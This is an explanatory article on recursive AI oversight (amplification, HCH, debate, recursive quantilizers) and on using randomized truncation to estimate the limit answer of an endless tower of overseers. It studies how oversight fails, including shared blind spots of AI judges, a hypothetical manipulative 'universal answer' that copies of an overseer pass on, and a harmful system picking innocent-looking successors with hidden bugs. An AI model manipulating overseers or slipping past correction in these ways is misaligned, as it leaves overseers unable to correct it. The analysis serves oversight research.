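# Randomized truncation and the infinite regress in recursive oversight

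## What is the infinite regress in recursive oversight?

Recursive oversight is a family of AI safety methods for judging work that a person cannot judge unaided. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI system, judges an answer or action with advice from further overseers, who may take advice from others. In the idealized versions of these methods, the consultation never ends. A real system has to stop it somewhere, and the stopping point can change the verdict. Randomized truncation is a technique from Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling. It stops an endless calculation at a random point and reweights the finished part so that the average over many runs equals the value of the full calculation.

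### Why the helpers need judging

Training an AI model requires a signal of whether its output was good. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of the material to judge a decision, and its results may take years to appear.

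An obvious response is to give the person an AI assistant that looks for flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that the assistant's report of a flaw may itself be wrong in a way too subtle for the person to see. Someone then has to look for flaws in that report, then in the reports of those flaws, and so on.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows this difficulty with current models. Committees of three human raters answered 3,957 questions from safety-relevant tasks and were right on 62.5% of them, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. When raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was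 observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop, but the raters became less accurate on the questions where an overseer is supposed to help.

Adding more AI judges on top does not obviously help. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that AI judges share a blind spot when they score answers without a reference solution. It finds that if verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, neither larger judges nor a more varied panel makes supervision trustworthy again. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) writes more generally that "infinite monitoring chains are inevitable" when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. His partial remedy is a consistency check. If two judges disagree about which tasks a third system completed correctly, one can deduce without knowing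 the answers that at least one judge has made a mistake. The check cannot detect a mistake when the judges agree on the same error, which is what a shared blind spot would produce.

### Amplification, distillation, HCH and debate

Researchers have proposed several ways to organize the helpers. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the main ones on the podcast AXRP using the question of where to go on holiday. A narrower version of her question is whether Bali is a good choice. An overseer might split this into three sub-questions, about the climate, the price of flights, and whether a passport will be ready in time.

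In amplification, the overseer passes each sub-question to a copy of an AI model and combines the replies into an answer. The overseer and the copies together should do somewhat better than the model alone. Distillation then trains the model to produce the combined system's answers directly, which is faster. The improved model becomes the new helper, and the cycle repeats. After one round the model imitates an overseer with helpers, and after two it imitates an overseer whose helpers have helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the combined system as Amp(*M*), where *M* is the model, and describes the training step as repeatedly teaching *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

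Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person, and they said explicitly that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

Amplification aims at an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagined a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Readers of the post asked how this recursion ends. One reply was that it depends on what Hugh does with each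 question. If he passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies is infinite and no one in it does any work. But answers can return up the chain if he answers the simple questions himself and splits only the complicated ones.

In debate, two AI systems compete for a judge's approval, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska as a vacation destination and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Amplification explores the whole tree of sub-questions, while a debate follows only the path through the tree of possible arguments that the two opponents think matters most. The regress remains because another reply is always possible.

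### Depth, increments and the limit

To say precisely what a cut does, suppose the top overseer gives Bali a score between 0 and 1. Cut the consultation off after $k$ levels, and let the overseers at the bottom receive a fixed default answer, such as "I don't know", to anything they ask. The score that the top overseer then gives is the depth-$k$ answer, $Y_k$. At depth 0 the top overseer has only defaults to go on. The change from one depth to the next is the increment, $\Delta_k = Y_k - Y_{k-1}$. With invented numbers, the holiday question might go like this:

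| Depth $k$ | News that reaches the top overseer | $Y_k$ | $\Delta_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; Bali sounds warm | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | the passport will be late | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 2 | an expedited service exists | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| 3 | the service costs extra | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 4 | flights to Bali are a little cheaper than expected | 0.65 | +0.01 |

Suppose that nothing deeper changes the score. Then 0.65 is the limit answer $Y$, the value that the depth-$k$ answers approach as $k$ grows. Any depth-$n$ answer is the starting answer plus the increments up to that depth:

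$$Y_n = Y_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n .$$

The limit answer is the same sum continued forever, if it converges, which the set-up does not guarantee. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, similarly defined a trainable version of HCH as the limit of a sequence of predictors, each of which learns to predict the one before. He added that training could never actually reach the limit, because that would take infinitely many steps.

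Greater depth also requires many more overseers. If every overseer consults $b$ others, where $b$ is the branching factor, a tree of depth $k$ contains $1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^k$ overseers. With three sub-questions each, a tree of depth 4 needs 121. Another commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels of people, ten questions each and a day of thinking per person. That tree holds 1,111,111,111 people and uses about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it would be roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, and conceded that most people are less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, because a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

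### How designers end the chain

The simplest remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. In the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater gets three turns of at most 100 words and then the judge decides. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a model writes an answer, a critique of the answer and a critique of the critique, and a person evaluates only the final output. Stopping at a fixed depth leaves an error equal to the sum of all the increments below the cut. In the holiday example, a cut at depth 1 gives 0.20, which is 0.45 too low, because it falls after the bad news but before the solution. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) derives the same kind of error for a simple model of debate in which each argument reveals one piece of evidence. The judge's final belief,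 measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), is off by the net strength of the evidence that neither side has revealed.

The depth can also depend on how the argument is going. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) chose when to stop and lost 0.05 points for every extra round, which gave them a reason to stop when another round seemed unlikely to help much. This saves effort, but it relies on the judge to recognize what is still missing. Irving and colleagues had advised against stopping when the judge feels ready. In their example, the judge may think Bali is obviously right after two statements because they have forgotten about the passport. Irving and colleagues would end the debate when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

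Distillation ends the chain differently, by replacing all the lower levels with a trained model. The top overseer then consults only one level, however deep the tree that the model imitates. But whatever the model gets wrong about the lower levels enters the top answer, and the next round of training can copy the mistake. Christiano drew a related distinction in his HCH post between a predictor that stands in for the human at every level and the same predictor's best guess about the full HCH. The former is easier to build but will generally predict worse.

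A chain can also end when the argument reaches a claim that the judge can check directly. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below a very large bound. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the disputed step is a probability. The verifier samples that step many times to check whether the claimed probability was close to the true one.

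Here the error comes from questions that do not reduce to anything checkable, and from judges who get the last step wrong. Barnes gave the example of a claim that a rule of thumb worked on all of a model's training data, which the judge in a debate could check only by going through the data. Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, could make a person reject a true claim at the bottom of the tree.

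### Bias, variance and the question of a random depth

If oversight stopped at a random depth, its output would be random. The output's expectation is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Its bias, as an estimate of the limit answer $Y$, is its expectation minus $Y$. Its variance is the average squared distance between an outcome and the expectation. Its average squared error, which measures how good the estimate is, equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

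If the overseer in the holiday question always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the depth-1 answer is 0.20 every time. It has no variance and a bias of −0.45, so its squared error is about 0.20. A procedure that reports 0.15 or 1.15 with equal probability has an expectation of 0.65, so it is unbiased, but its variance is 0.25. On a single run it is slightly worse than the depth-1 answer, and one of its possible reports, 1.15, is not a valid score. It does better when repeated, because the average of 100 independent runs has a variance of 0.0025, while the average of 100 depth-1 answers is still 0.45 too low.

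Whether random or fixed truncation is better depends on the budget. *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Cost* (2018) compares the two and proves that, if the budget is small enough, anyone who gives variance any weight should prefer fixed truncation.

An estimate is "unbiased" here if it equals the limit answer on average, even if the overseers are prejudiced. If every overseer in the tower shares the same false belief, the limit answer contains it, and so, on average, does an unbiased estimate. Randomized truncation could remove only the error that comes from stopping early. The question for recursive oversight is whether a random stopping depth can do this with a finite expected amount of work and finite variance. If the expected work were infinite, no budget would cover the average run, and infinite variance would let rare, enormous corrections keep disrupting the averages.

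### Existing work on random depth

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to apply randomized truncation directly to amplification or debate. The technique itself is old. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) traces it to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam and uses it to speed up optimization. The closest mathematical analogue to a series of overseers who are themselves overseen is the repeatedly nested expectation, an average of quantities that depend on further averages, and so on. *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations* (2023) gives an unbiased estimator for it, for any finite number of nestings fixed in advance.

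The nearest designs in oversight randomize a single extra level. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge scores every case and a human audits each one with a known probability. After an audit, the estimator adds the difference between the human's label and the label predicted from the AI score, divided by the probability of the audit. If humans audit one case in ten, each correction counts ten times. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor. In the notation above, this is a tower with one increment. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an AI auditor that can send an answer on to a more expensive procedure, such as a debate. In an appendix, they also consider random review by an expensive judge. This uses the same kind of reweighting and has high variance when reviews are rare.

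Other related papers use similar statistical methods but don't involve recursion. *PS-PPO* (2026) cuts a model's responses at random points during training from human feedback and reweights what remains so that the cut introduces no bias. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) analyses a randomly truncated estimator that is built from preference comparisons and whose weights occasionally produce very large values. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased measure of an AI system's performance from the judgments of experts who can only rule answers out.

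The closest proposal to using a random depth in amplification itself is a comment on a forum post. The post, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, describes a way to approximate HCH in which a second model predicts which sub-answer is weakest, and the procedure explores that branch. The commenter suggested instead flipping a biased coin for each sub-question to decide whether to go deeper or accept the model's own answer. This would make the depth random, but without reweighting, the average would in general still differ from the limit answer. The results below that connect the two fields are therefore new derivations from the Monte Carlo theory, and no experiment appears to have tested them on human or AI overseers.

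## Does an infinite tower of overseers have a definite answer?

Randomized truncation is meant to give an unbiased estimate of the limit answer, which exists only if the depth-$k$ answers converge as $k$ grows. The definition of HCH requires only that the machine's answers match those Hugh would give with its help, and doesn't mention depth. Some towers meet that requirement but have no limit answer, and others have a limit answer that is plainly wrong.

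### HCH as a fixed-point equation

Let $f$ stand for a complete list of answers, one for every question that anyone could ask. Give Hugh a machine that replies from this list, put every question to him, and write down what he says. The result is a new list, $H(f)$. The definition of HCH requires the two lists to match:

$$f = H(f).$$

A list that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of $H$. There may be one fixed point, several, or none.

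Cutting the tower off at a finite depth is one way to look for a fixed point. We start with a list of default answers and apply $H$ repeatedly. The first application gives the depth-0 answers, the second the depth-1 answers, and so on. If these lists converge, and small changes in the helpers' answers never cause jumps in Hugh's, the limit is a fixed point.

Even very simple towers can vary a lot. Suppose each overseer passes a single question to one helper, receives a score $x$ between 0 and 1, and applies the same rule to $x$. The default score is 0.

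| What each overseer does | Score reported | Fixed points | Depth-$k$ answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| relies partly on the helper | $0.375 + 0.375x$ | 0.6 | 0.375, 0.516, 0.568, … approaching 0.6 |
| repeats the helper | $x$ | every score | 0, 0, 0, … |
| reverses the helper | $1 - x$ | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| halves the helper's score, but says 1 on hearing 0 | $x/2$, or 1 if $x = 0$ | none | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … approaching 0 |

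The last rule might describe someone who discounts any concern a helper raises but panics when told there is none. The answers approach 0, but 0 is not a fixed point, because an overseer who heard 0 would answer 1.

### When the answer is unique

In the comments under Christiano's HCH post, Richard Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense. This is one way to guarantee a unique answer. Suppose every question has a whole-number size, and Hugh needs no help with questions of size 0. He then answers those the same way whatever machine he has. His answers to questions of size 1 depend only on his answers to questions of size 0, so they are fixed too, and the same argument applies to each larger size in turn. A question of size $n$ has its final answer at depth $n$, so all later increments are zero.

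Another commenter, Vaniver, gave an example from mathematics. Hugh cannot prove a conjecture, but he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for those. The copy of Hugh who works on the first lemma asks for lemmas of his own, and so on until a copy can prove his lemma directly. Different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. Kennaway doubted that Hugh would gain much from asking only smaller questions. He thought the tower would give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, and would give it sooner only if the machine could simulate Hugh faster than Hugh thinks.

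Questions about policy or values have no obvious size. The answer can still be unique if each overseer passes on only part of any disagreement among the helpers. Take any two lists of answers, $f$ and $g$, and let $D$ be the largest gap between them on any question. Suppose the gap between $H(f)$ and $H(g)$ is never more than $cD$, for some constant $c$ below 1. If $f$ and $g$ are both fixed points, $H$ leaves them unchanged, so $D \le cD$. This requires $D = 0$, so $f$ and $g$ are the same list.

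The same reasoning shows that the depth-$k$ answers converge. If $D_1$ is the largest change on any question between depth 0 and depth 1, then

$$|\Delta_k| \le c^{\,k-1} D_1 ,$$

and the error that remains at depth $k$ is at most $c^k D_1/(1-c)$. With $c = 0.5$ and $D_1 = 0.6$, the error at depth 10 is at most about 0.0012. Mathematicians call such an $H$ a contraction. Whether real overseers behave like one is an empirical question.

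A similar regress arises in philosophy if every belief needs support from a further belief and that support is only probable. C. I. Lewis held that the first belief's probability would then fall to zero unless the chain ended in something certain, and he and Hans Reichenbach disputed the point from 1930 to 1952. The corresponding worry about oversight is that a tall enough tower of overseers who are each 90% reliable is worthless, because 0.9 multiplied by itself repeatedly approaches zero.

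Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, show that Lewis was wrong because the multiplication leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though its support is false. In one of their examples, each claim has a probability of 3/4 if the next claim is true and 3/8 if it is false. This is the rule of partial reliance in the table above. As the chain gets longer, the probability of the first claim approaches 0.6 whether the claim at the bottom is certainly true or certainly false. Their book is about justification in general, and treating its claims as overseers' verdicts is a new application.

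A constant factor is a strong assumption, because overseers deep in the tower might mostly repeat what they hear. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also show that when the factor varies from link to link, the bottom claim loses all its influence only if the product of the factors falls to zero. In one example the factors are $1 - 1/4$, $1 - 1/9$, $1 - 1/16$ and so on. Every link reduces the bottom claim's influence, but the product never falls below 1/2, and the value at the top approaches 0.375 if the bottom claim is false and 0.875 if it is true. With the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the product does fall to zero, but so slowly that the bottom claim still has 1% of its original influence after 99 links.

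Consulting more helpers also makes a contraction less likely. Suppose a change of 1 in a helper's score can move the overseer's score by 0.4. Then $c$ is 0.4 with one helper, but it can be 1.2 with three helpers who can all be wrong in the same direction, and the argument for a unique answer no longer works.

### Many fixed points, some of them bad

A commenter, cousin_it, objected that a large number of different answer lists would probably satisfy the definition of HCH, and that some of them could be very strange. One possibility is a "universal answer", a message so manipulative that any copy of Hugh who reads it passes it on as his own reply. The machine would then predict Hugh correctly, as the definition requires. Cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

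Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined if the queries are not well-founded, that is, if a chain of questions can go on forever. He replied that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out and should not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

The choice of default matters because a tower that starts from "I don't know" can reach the universal answer only if some overseer comes up with it unprompted. Distillation has less protection. If developers train a model to match the answers Hugh gives with that model's help, training stops correcting the model at any fixed point, good or bad, because its predictions already match Hugh's answers.

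Bad fixed points can also arise in ordinary problems. Alignment researchers have discussed a chain in which an overseer has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a helper for 2 × 100. The helper turns this back into 100 + 100 and asks someone else. The overseer at the bottom has nobody to ask and says 150, and everyone above repeats it. A longer chain does not help, because $Y_k$ is 150 for every $k$ and every increment is zero, so the limit exists but is wrong. The fixed-point equation requires only that the two questions have the same answer, so every number is a solution, including 200.

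This is a problem for anyone who tests a tower by making it deeper and checking whether the answer changes. Randomized truncation would not help either, because it would return 150 on every run, with no variance and no bias relative to the limit answer. A default of "I don't know" would be safer, because the top overseer would receive that answer at every depth and could notice that nobody had done the sum.

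Circular questions do not always cause this trouble. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe three claims about a man, Peter: that he has read parts of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, that he is a philosopher, and that he knows a particular doctrine of Kant's. He is more likely to have read the book if he is a philosopher, to be a philosopher if he knows the doctrine, and to know the doctrine if he has read the book. The three probabilities still have unique values, 0.711, 0.679 and 0.684 respectively, because each link passes on only part of the uncertainty.

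The same fix works for the arithmetic example. Suppose every overseer above the bottom one does the sum correctly, but gives their own result a weight of only 10% and the helper's answer 90%. The initial error of 50 then shrinks by a tenth at each step and drops below 1 after 38 steps.

### When each level reverses the one below

Suppose instead that every helper is a critic, and that a critique is convincing unless a further critique defeats it. An answer that nobody criticizes stands. One critique defeats it, a critique of that critique restores it, and so on. The verdict therefore depends only on which side spoke last. If 1 means that the answer stands and 0 means that it falls, the depth-$k$ verdicts are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which have no limit. The increments alternate between −1 and +1, so the sum of their absolute values is infinite.

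The equation $x = 1 - x$ nevertheless has exactly one solution, 0.5. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show that such solutions exist very generally if answers can be random. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than $p$?", and the program can consult the same oracle. Random answers avoid a paradox when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal odds, the program returns 1 with probability exactly $p = 0.5$, and at that value the rules allow either answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates the proof that such oracles exist using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which does not require $H$ to be a contraction.

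A proof that an answer exists does not show that it is the only one. Fallenstein and colleagues also consider agents who use the oracle to play a game against each other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. For every such equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Two drivers who want only to keep to the same side of the road have one equilibrium in which both keep left and another in which both keep right, so at least two oracles are consistent with their game.

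Even if a solution exists, a deeper tower may not get closer to it. When each overseer fully reverses the helper's answer, the tower gives 0.5 only if the default was already 0.5. Convergence requires some damping. If each overseer reversed the helper's distance from 0.5 but shrank it by a tenth, the depth-$k$ answers would be 0.95, 0.10, 0.86 and so on, approaching 0.5.

### Budgets and context

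A budget artificially makes each question smaller than the last. Each overseer receives a number along with the question and has to pass a smaller number to the helpers. Every chain then ends, so each starting budget gives a finite tower with a unique answer. But budgets don't make that answer any better. In the arithmetic example, it is 150 for every budget.

Vaniver suggested that Hugh could also pass down the history of the question. An overseer who received 100 + 100 and could see that it had already turned into 2 × 100 and back might notice the loop and do the sum. A stuck overseer could report this back up the chain.

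This works only if someone recognizes the loop. Rephrasing can disguise a repeated question, and the history gets longer with every level while the time for reading it stays the same. Some endless chains also never repeat a question. One overseer could replace 100 + 100 with 101 + 99, the next could replace that with 102 + 98, and so on forever, without the questions getting any easier. Debate allows other remedies, such as penalizing the debaters for each further level.

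### Feedback about feedback

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a related regress in *Learning Normativity*. People sometimes give an AI system bad feedback. They might judge less carefully just before lunch, for example. Ideally the system would learn to allow for this, but then it would need feedback about how to interpret feedback, which could also be wrong. Similarly, designers who cannot say what a system should value can have it learn values, and if they cannot say how it should learn them, it can learn that too. Demski thought each step gains something but leaves a new problem one level up, and he wanted every level to be open to correction.

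Nobody could train infinitely many levels separately, so Demski proposed collapsing them into a single learner. His model uses quantilizers, which rank a set of mostly safe options and choose at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. In the recursive version, the ranking and the set of options both come from earlier rounds of quantilization. The process is finished when another round would not change the distribution of results.

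That is another fixed point, and Demski expected "lots of crazy fixed points". The process might reach different ones depending on where it starts, or it might not reach any. He also described how a harmful system present at the start could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. The original would then be absent from the final distribution, so nobody could correct it there.

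His follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, explains why repetition is dangerous. If a random option has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the quantilizer chooses from the top 10%, the chance of catastrophe in that round is at most 1%. After 100 such rounds, the bound on the total risk is 100%, which is too high to be useful. The total stays small only if later rounds are much safer than earlier ones. A comment under the post tentatively suggests requiring each round to halve the risk, which would keep the total below 2% in this example. This resembles the contraction condition, applied to risk instead of scores. Demski did not see how to show that the risk would fall fast enough.

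An infinite series of doubts about doubts can converge to a definite probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's example in which the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9, and so on. Rescher thought that anyone in this position would know effectively nothing. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add the assumption that each claim has a probability of 0.3 if the statement about its probability is false. The original claim then has a probability of 0.84 after one revision, followed by 0.804, 0.7824 and eventually 0.75. The limit depends on their assumption. Changing 0.3 to 0.5 would give a limit of 0.83, and changing it to 0 would give a limit of 0. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for feedback on an AI system, and they could be different at every level.

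It is therefore unclear whether Demski's levels converge. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, pointed out that collapsing the levels requires their total useful information to be finite. If each level gave more relevant feedback than the one before, the increments would not shrink. The reviewers also saw no guarantee that different systems examining themselves would reach the same conclusions.

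A commenter on the follow-up asked whether Demski would be content with five levels if people could not give feedback at level six or above. Demski wanted the system to extrapolate to the higher levels, but acknowledged that the most obvious extrapolation would copy people's ineptitude there. He proposed teaching the system to reason as if it had received the feedback that people with more working memory would have given. The increments beyond level five would then come from the system's extrapolation, with no human feedback at those levels to check them.

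### What an estimator can inherit

The expected value of an unbiased estimator is the limit of the depth-$k$ answers, whether that limit is good or bad, because the estimator uses only the starting answer and the increments, which don't show whether the overseers could have settled on a better fixed point. If the answers alternate forever, there is no limit to estimate, even when the fixed-point equation has a solution.

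Running the tower from two different defaults would be a partial check. If $H$ is a contraction and scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the two runs at depth $k$ is at most $c^{\,k+1}$, so it shrinks to zero as the tower gets deeper. In the arithmetic example, defaults of 150 and 200 give 150 and 200 at every depth, which shows that the answer depends on the default. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence, because both could reach the same universal answer if some overseer invented it along the way.

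## How can stopping at random give the right answer on average?

Suppose the depth-$k$ answers converge to a limit $Y$. Randomized truncation can then recover $Y$ on average by reweighting. Most runs stop before the deep levels of the tower, so the few runs that reach them have to give those levels extra weight, just as each correction counts ten times when humans audit one case in ten.

### The Russian roulette estimator

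The limit answer is the starting answer plus all the increments:

$$Y = Y_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 + \dots$$

Before the overseers begin, draw a random whole number $N$, the depth at which consultation will stop. Let $P(N \ge k)$ be the probability that the run reaches level $k$. The Russian roulette estimator adds up the increments as far as level $N$ and divides each one by the probability of reaching it:

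$$Z = Y_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_k}{P(N \ge k)} .$$

We can draw $N$ by tossing a coin before each further level and stopping at the first tails. With a fair coin, half of all runs reach level 1, so $\Delta_1$ is multiplied by 2 when it appears. A quarter reach level 2, so $\Delta_2$ is multiplied by 4. In general, if the continuation probability is $r$, then $P(N \ge k) = r^k$.

The proof that $Z$ is unbiased is short. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the run reaches level $k$ and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $I_k$ is $P(N \ge k)$. Then

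$$E[Z] = Y_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \Delta_k \, \frac{E[I_k]}{P(N \ge k)} = Y_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \Delta_k = Y .$$

The probabilities cancel, so the average is the same for any distribution of $N$ that gives every level some chance of being reached. McLeish (2010), in *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator*, concluded that almost any sequence of approximations that converges on average can be turned into an unbiased estimate of its limit, though this adds randomness.

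The first step of the proof averages each term separately and then adds up the averages, which can go wrong when there are infinitely many terms. Glynn and Rhee (2014), in *Exact Estimation for Markov Chain Equilibrium Expectations*, give a condition that makes it safe:

$$E\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} |\Delta_k|\right] < \infty .$$

If the overseers always give the same answers to the same inputs, the condition is that the absolute sizes of the increments have a finite sum. If the answers are partly random, the expected value of that sum must be finite, and the estimator's target is the average limit answer. The condition is sufficient because the reweighting leaves the average absolute size of each term unchanged. A contraction always meets the condition because the absolute sizes of its increments add up to at most $D_1/(1-c)$.

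The tower of critics whose verdicts alternate between 1 and 0 does not meet this condition. With a fair coin, the estimator returns 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11 for stopping depths 0 to 4. Each further level halves the probability of stopping there but roughly doubles the size of the result, so the contributions to the average never shrink toward zero. The average over more and more runs would keep jumping and never settle. A single run would not reveal this, because a tower whose verdicts converge to a limit could also produce a 1 or a 3.

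### One chain worked by hand

Suppose that each overseer reports 0.4 plus half of the helper's score, and that the default score is 0. The depth-$k$ answers are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, or

$$Y_k = 0.8 - \frac{0.4}{2^k},$$

so the limit answer is 0.8. The increments are $\Delta_k = 0.4/2^k$. A fair coin gives $P(N \ge k) = 1/2^k$. Each increment is half the size of the one before and counts twice as much, so every weighted increment is 0.4 and the estimate is simply

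$$Z = 0.4 + 0.4N .$$

| Stopping depth $N$ | Probability | Depth-$N$ answer $Y_N$ | Estimate $Z$ | Probability × $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.700 | 1.20 | 0.1500 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.750 | 1.60 | 0.1000 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 0.775 | 2.00 | 0.0625 |
| 5 or more | 1/32 | 0.7875 or more | 2.40 or more | 0.0875 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, as it should. The average of $N$ is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, which also gives an average $Z$ of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The variance of $N$ is 2, so the variance of $Z$ is $0.4^2 \times 2 = 0.32$. Reducing the standard error (the typical error of an average) to 0.01 would take 3,200 runs.

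A single run is not much use. Half of all runs return 0.4, which is the score the top overseer would have given with no advice. Only a quarter return the right answer, 0.8, and the remaining quarter return at least 1.2, which is not a valid score. The largest results still have to be kept, because the average depends on them. Discarding every run that reached level 5, about 3% of the total, would lower the average from 0.8 to 0.735.

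The proof of unbiasedness in *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (Lyne, Girolami and colleagues, 2015) explains this shortfall. It adds up the contributions of all runs that stop at depth $n$ or earlier. The total is $Y_n$ minus a remainder, which is the estimate at depth $n$ multiplied by the probability of going deeper. For $n = 4$, the total is $0.775 - 2.00/32 = 0.7125$, the sum of the first five rows in the table. As $n$ grows, $Y_n$ approaches the limit answer and the remainder goes to zero.

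### Stopping at random without the weights

An easy mistake is to stop at a random depth and report the answer $Y_N$ as it stands. The average is then

$$E[Y_N] = Y_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge k)\,\Delta_k ,$$

so each increment shrinks in proportion to the chance of missing it. In the chain above, this gives $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 + \dots \approx 0.533$. The result is a weighted average of mostly shallow answers, and more runs only pin down 0.533 more precisely. Always stopping at depth 1 would involve the same average amount of consultation and would give 0.6, which is closer to the limit.

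Random stopping without weights can also come close to the right answer by accident. In the holiday example, where the limit answer is 0.65, stopping by a fair coin without weights gives an average of about 0.618, whereas stopping at depth 1 gives 0.20. The random depth does better only because the second increment nearly cancels the first. With the weights, the average equals the limit answer for any increments that meet the summability condition.

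Stopping early can also push results consistently in one direction. In *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations*, Potapczynski, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied a step-by-step method for solving large systems of equations, which statisticians use to fit flexible curves to data. They proved that stopping the method early understates the importance of a model's fit to the data and overstates the penalty for complexity. In their experiments, this made the fitted curves too smooth.

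### Computing a single increment

The single-term estimator draws one level $K$, with probability $q_k$ of choosing level $k$, and uses only that increment:

$$Z' = Y_0 + \frac{\Delta_K}{q_K} .$$

Its average is

$$E[Z'] = Y_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} q_k\,\frac{\Delta_k}{q_k} = Y ,$$

under the same condition on the increments as before. Every level with a nonzero increment has to have some chance of selection.

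In the worked chain with $q_k = 1/2^k$, the ratio $\Delta_K/q_K$ is 0.4 whichever level comes up, so this estimator always gives 0.8 and has no variance. This is because the selection probabilities happen to be proportional to the increments. Choosing them that way on purpose would require knowing the relative sizes of all the increments in advance.

The method does worse on the holiday example, where the four increments are −0.60, +0.50, −0.06 and +0.01. If each has a 1/4 chance of selection, the possible estimates are −1.60, 2.80, 0.56 and 0.84. They do average 0.65, but two of the four are far outside the range of valid scores. Georgoulas, Hillston and Sanguinetti (2015), in *Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations*, warn that a poor choice of probabilities can make the variance infinite. Lyne and colleagues report that Russian roulette performs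 better in practice, although the worked chain shows that this is not always true.

The single-term estimator also saves less work than you might expect from its formula. Finding the increment at level 8 still requires running the tower to depth 8 and again to depth 7, so the estimator skips only the separate answers at depths 1 to 6.

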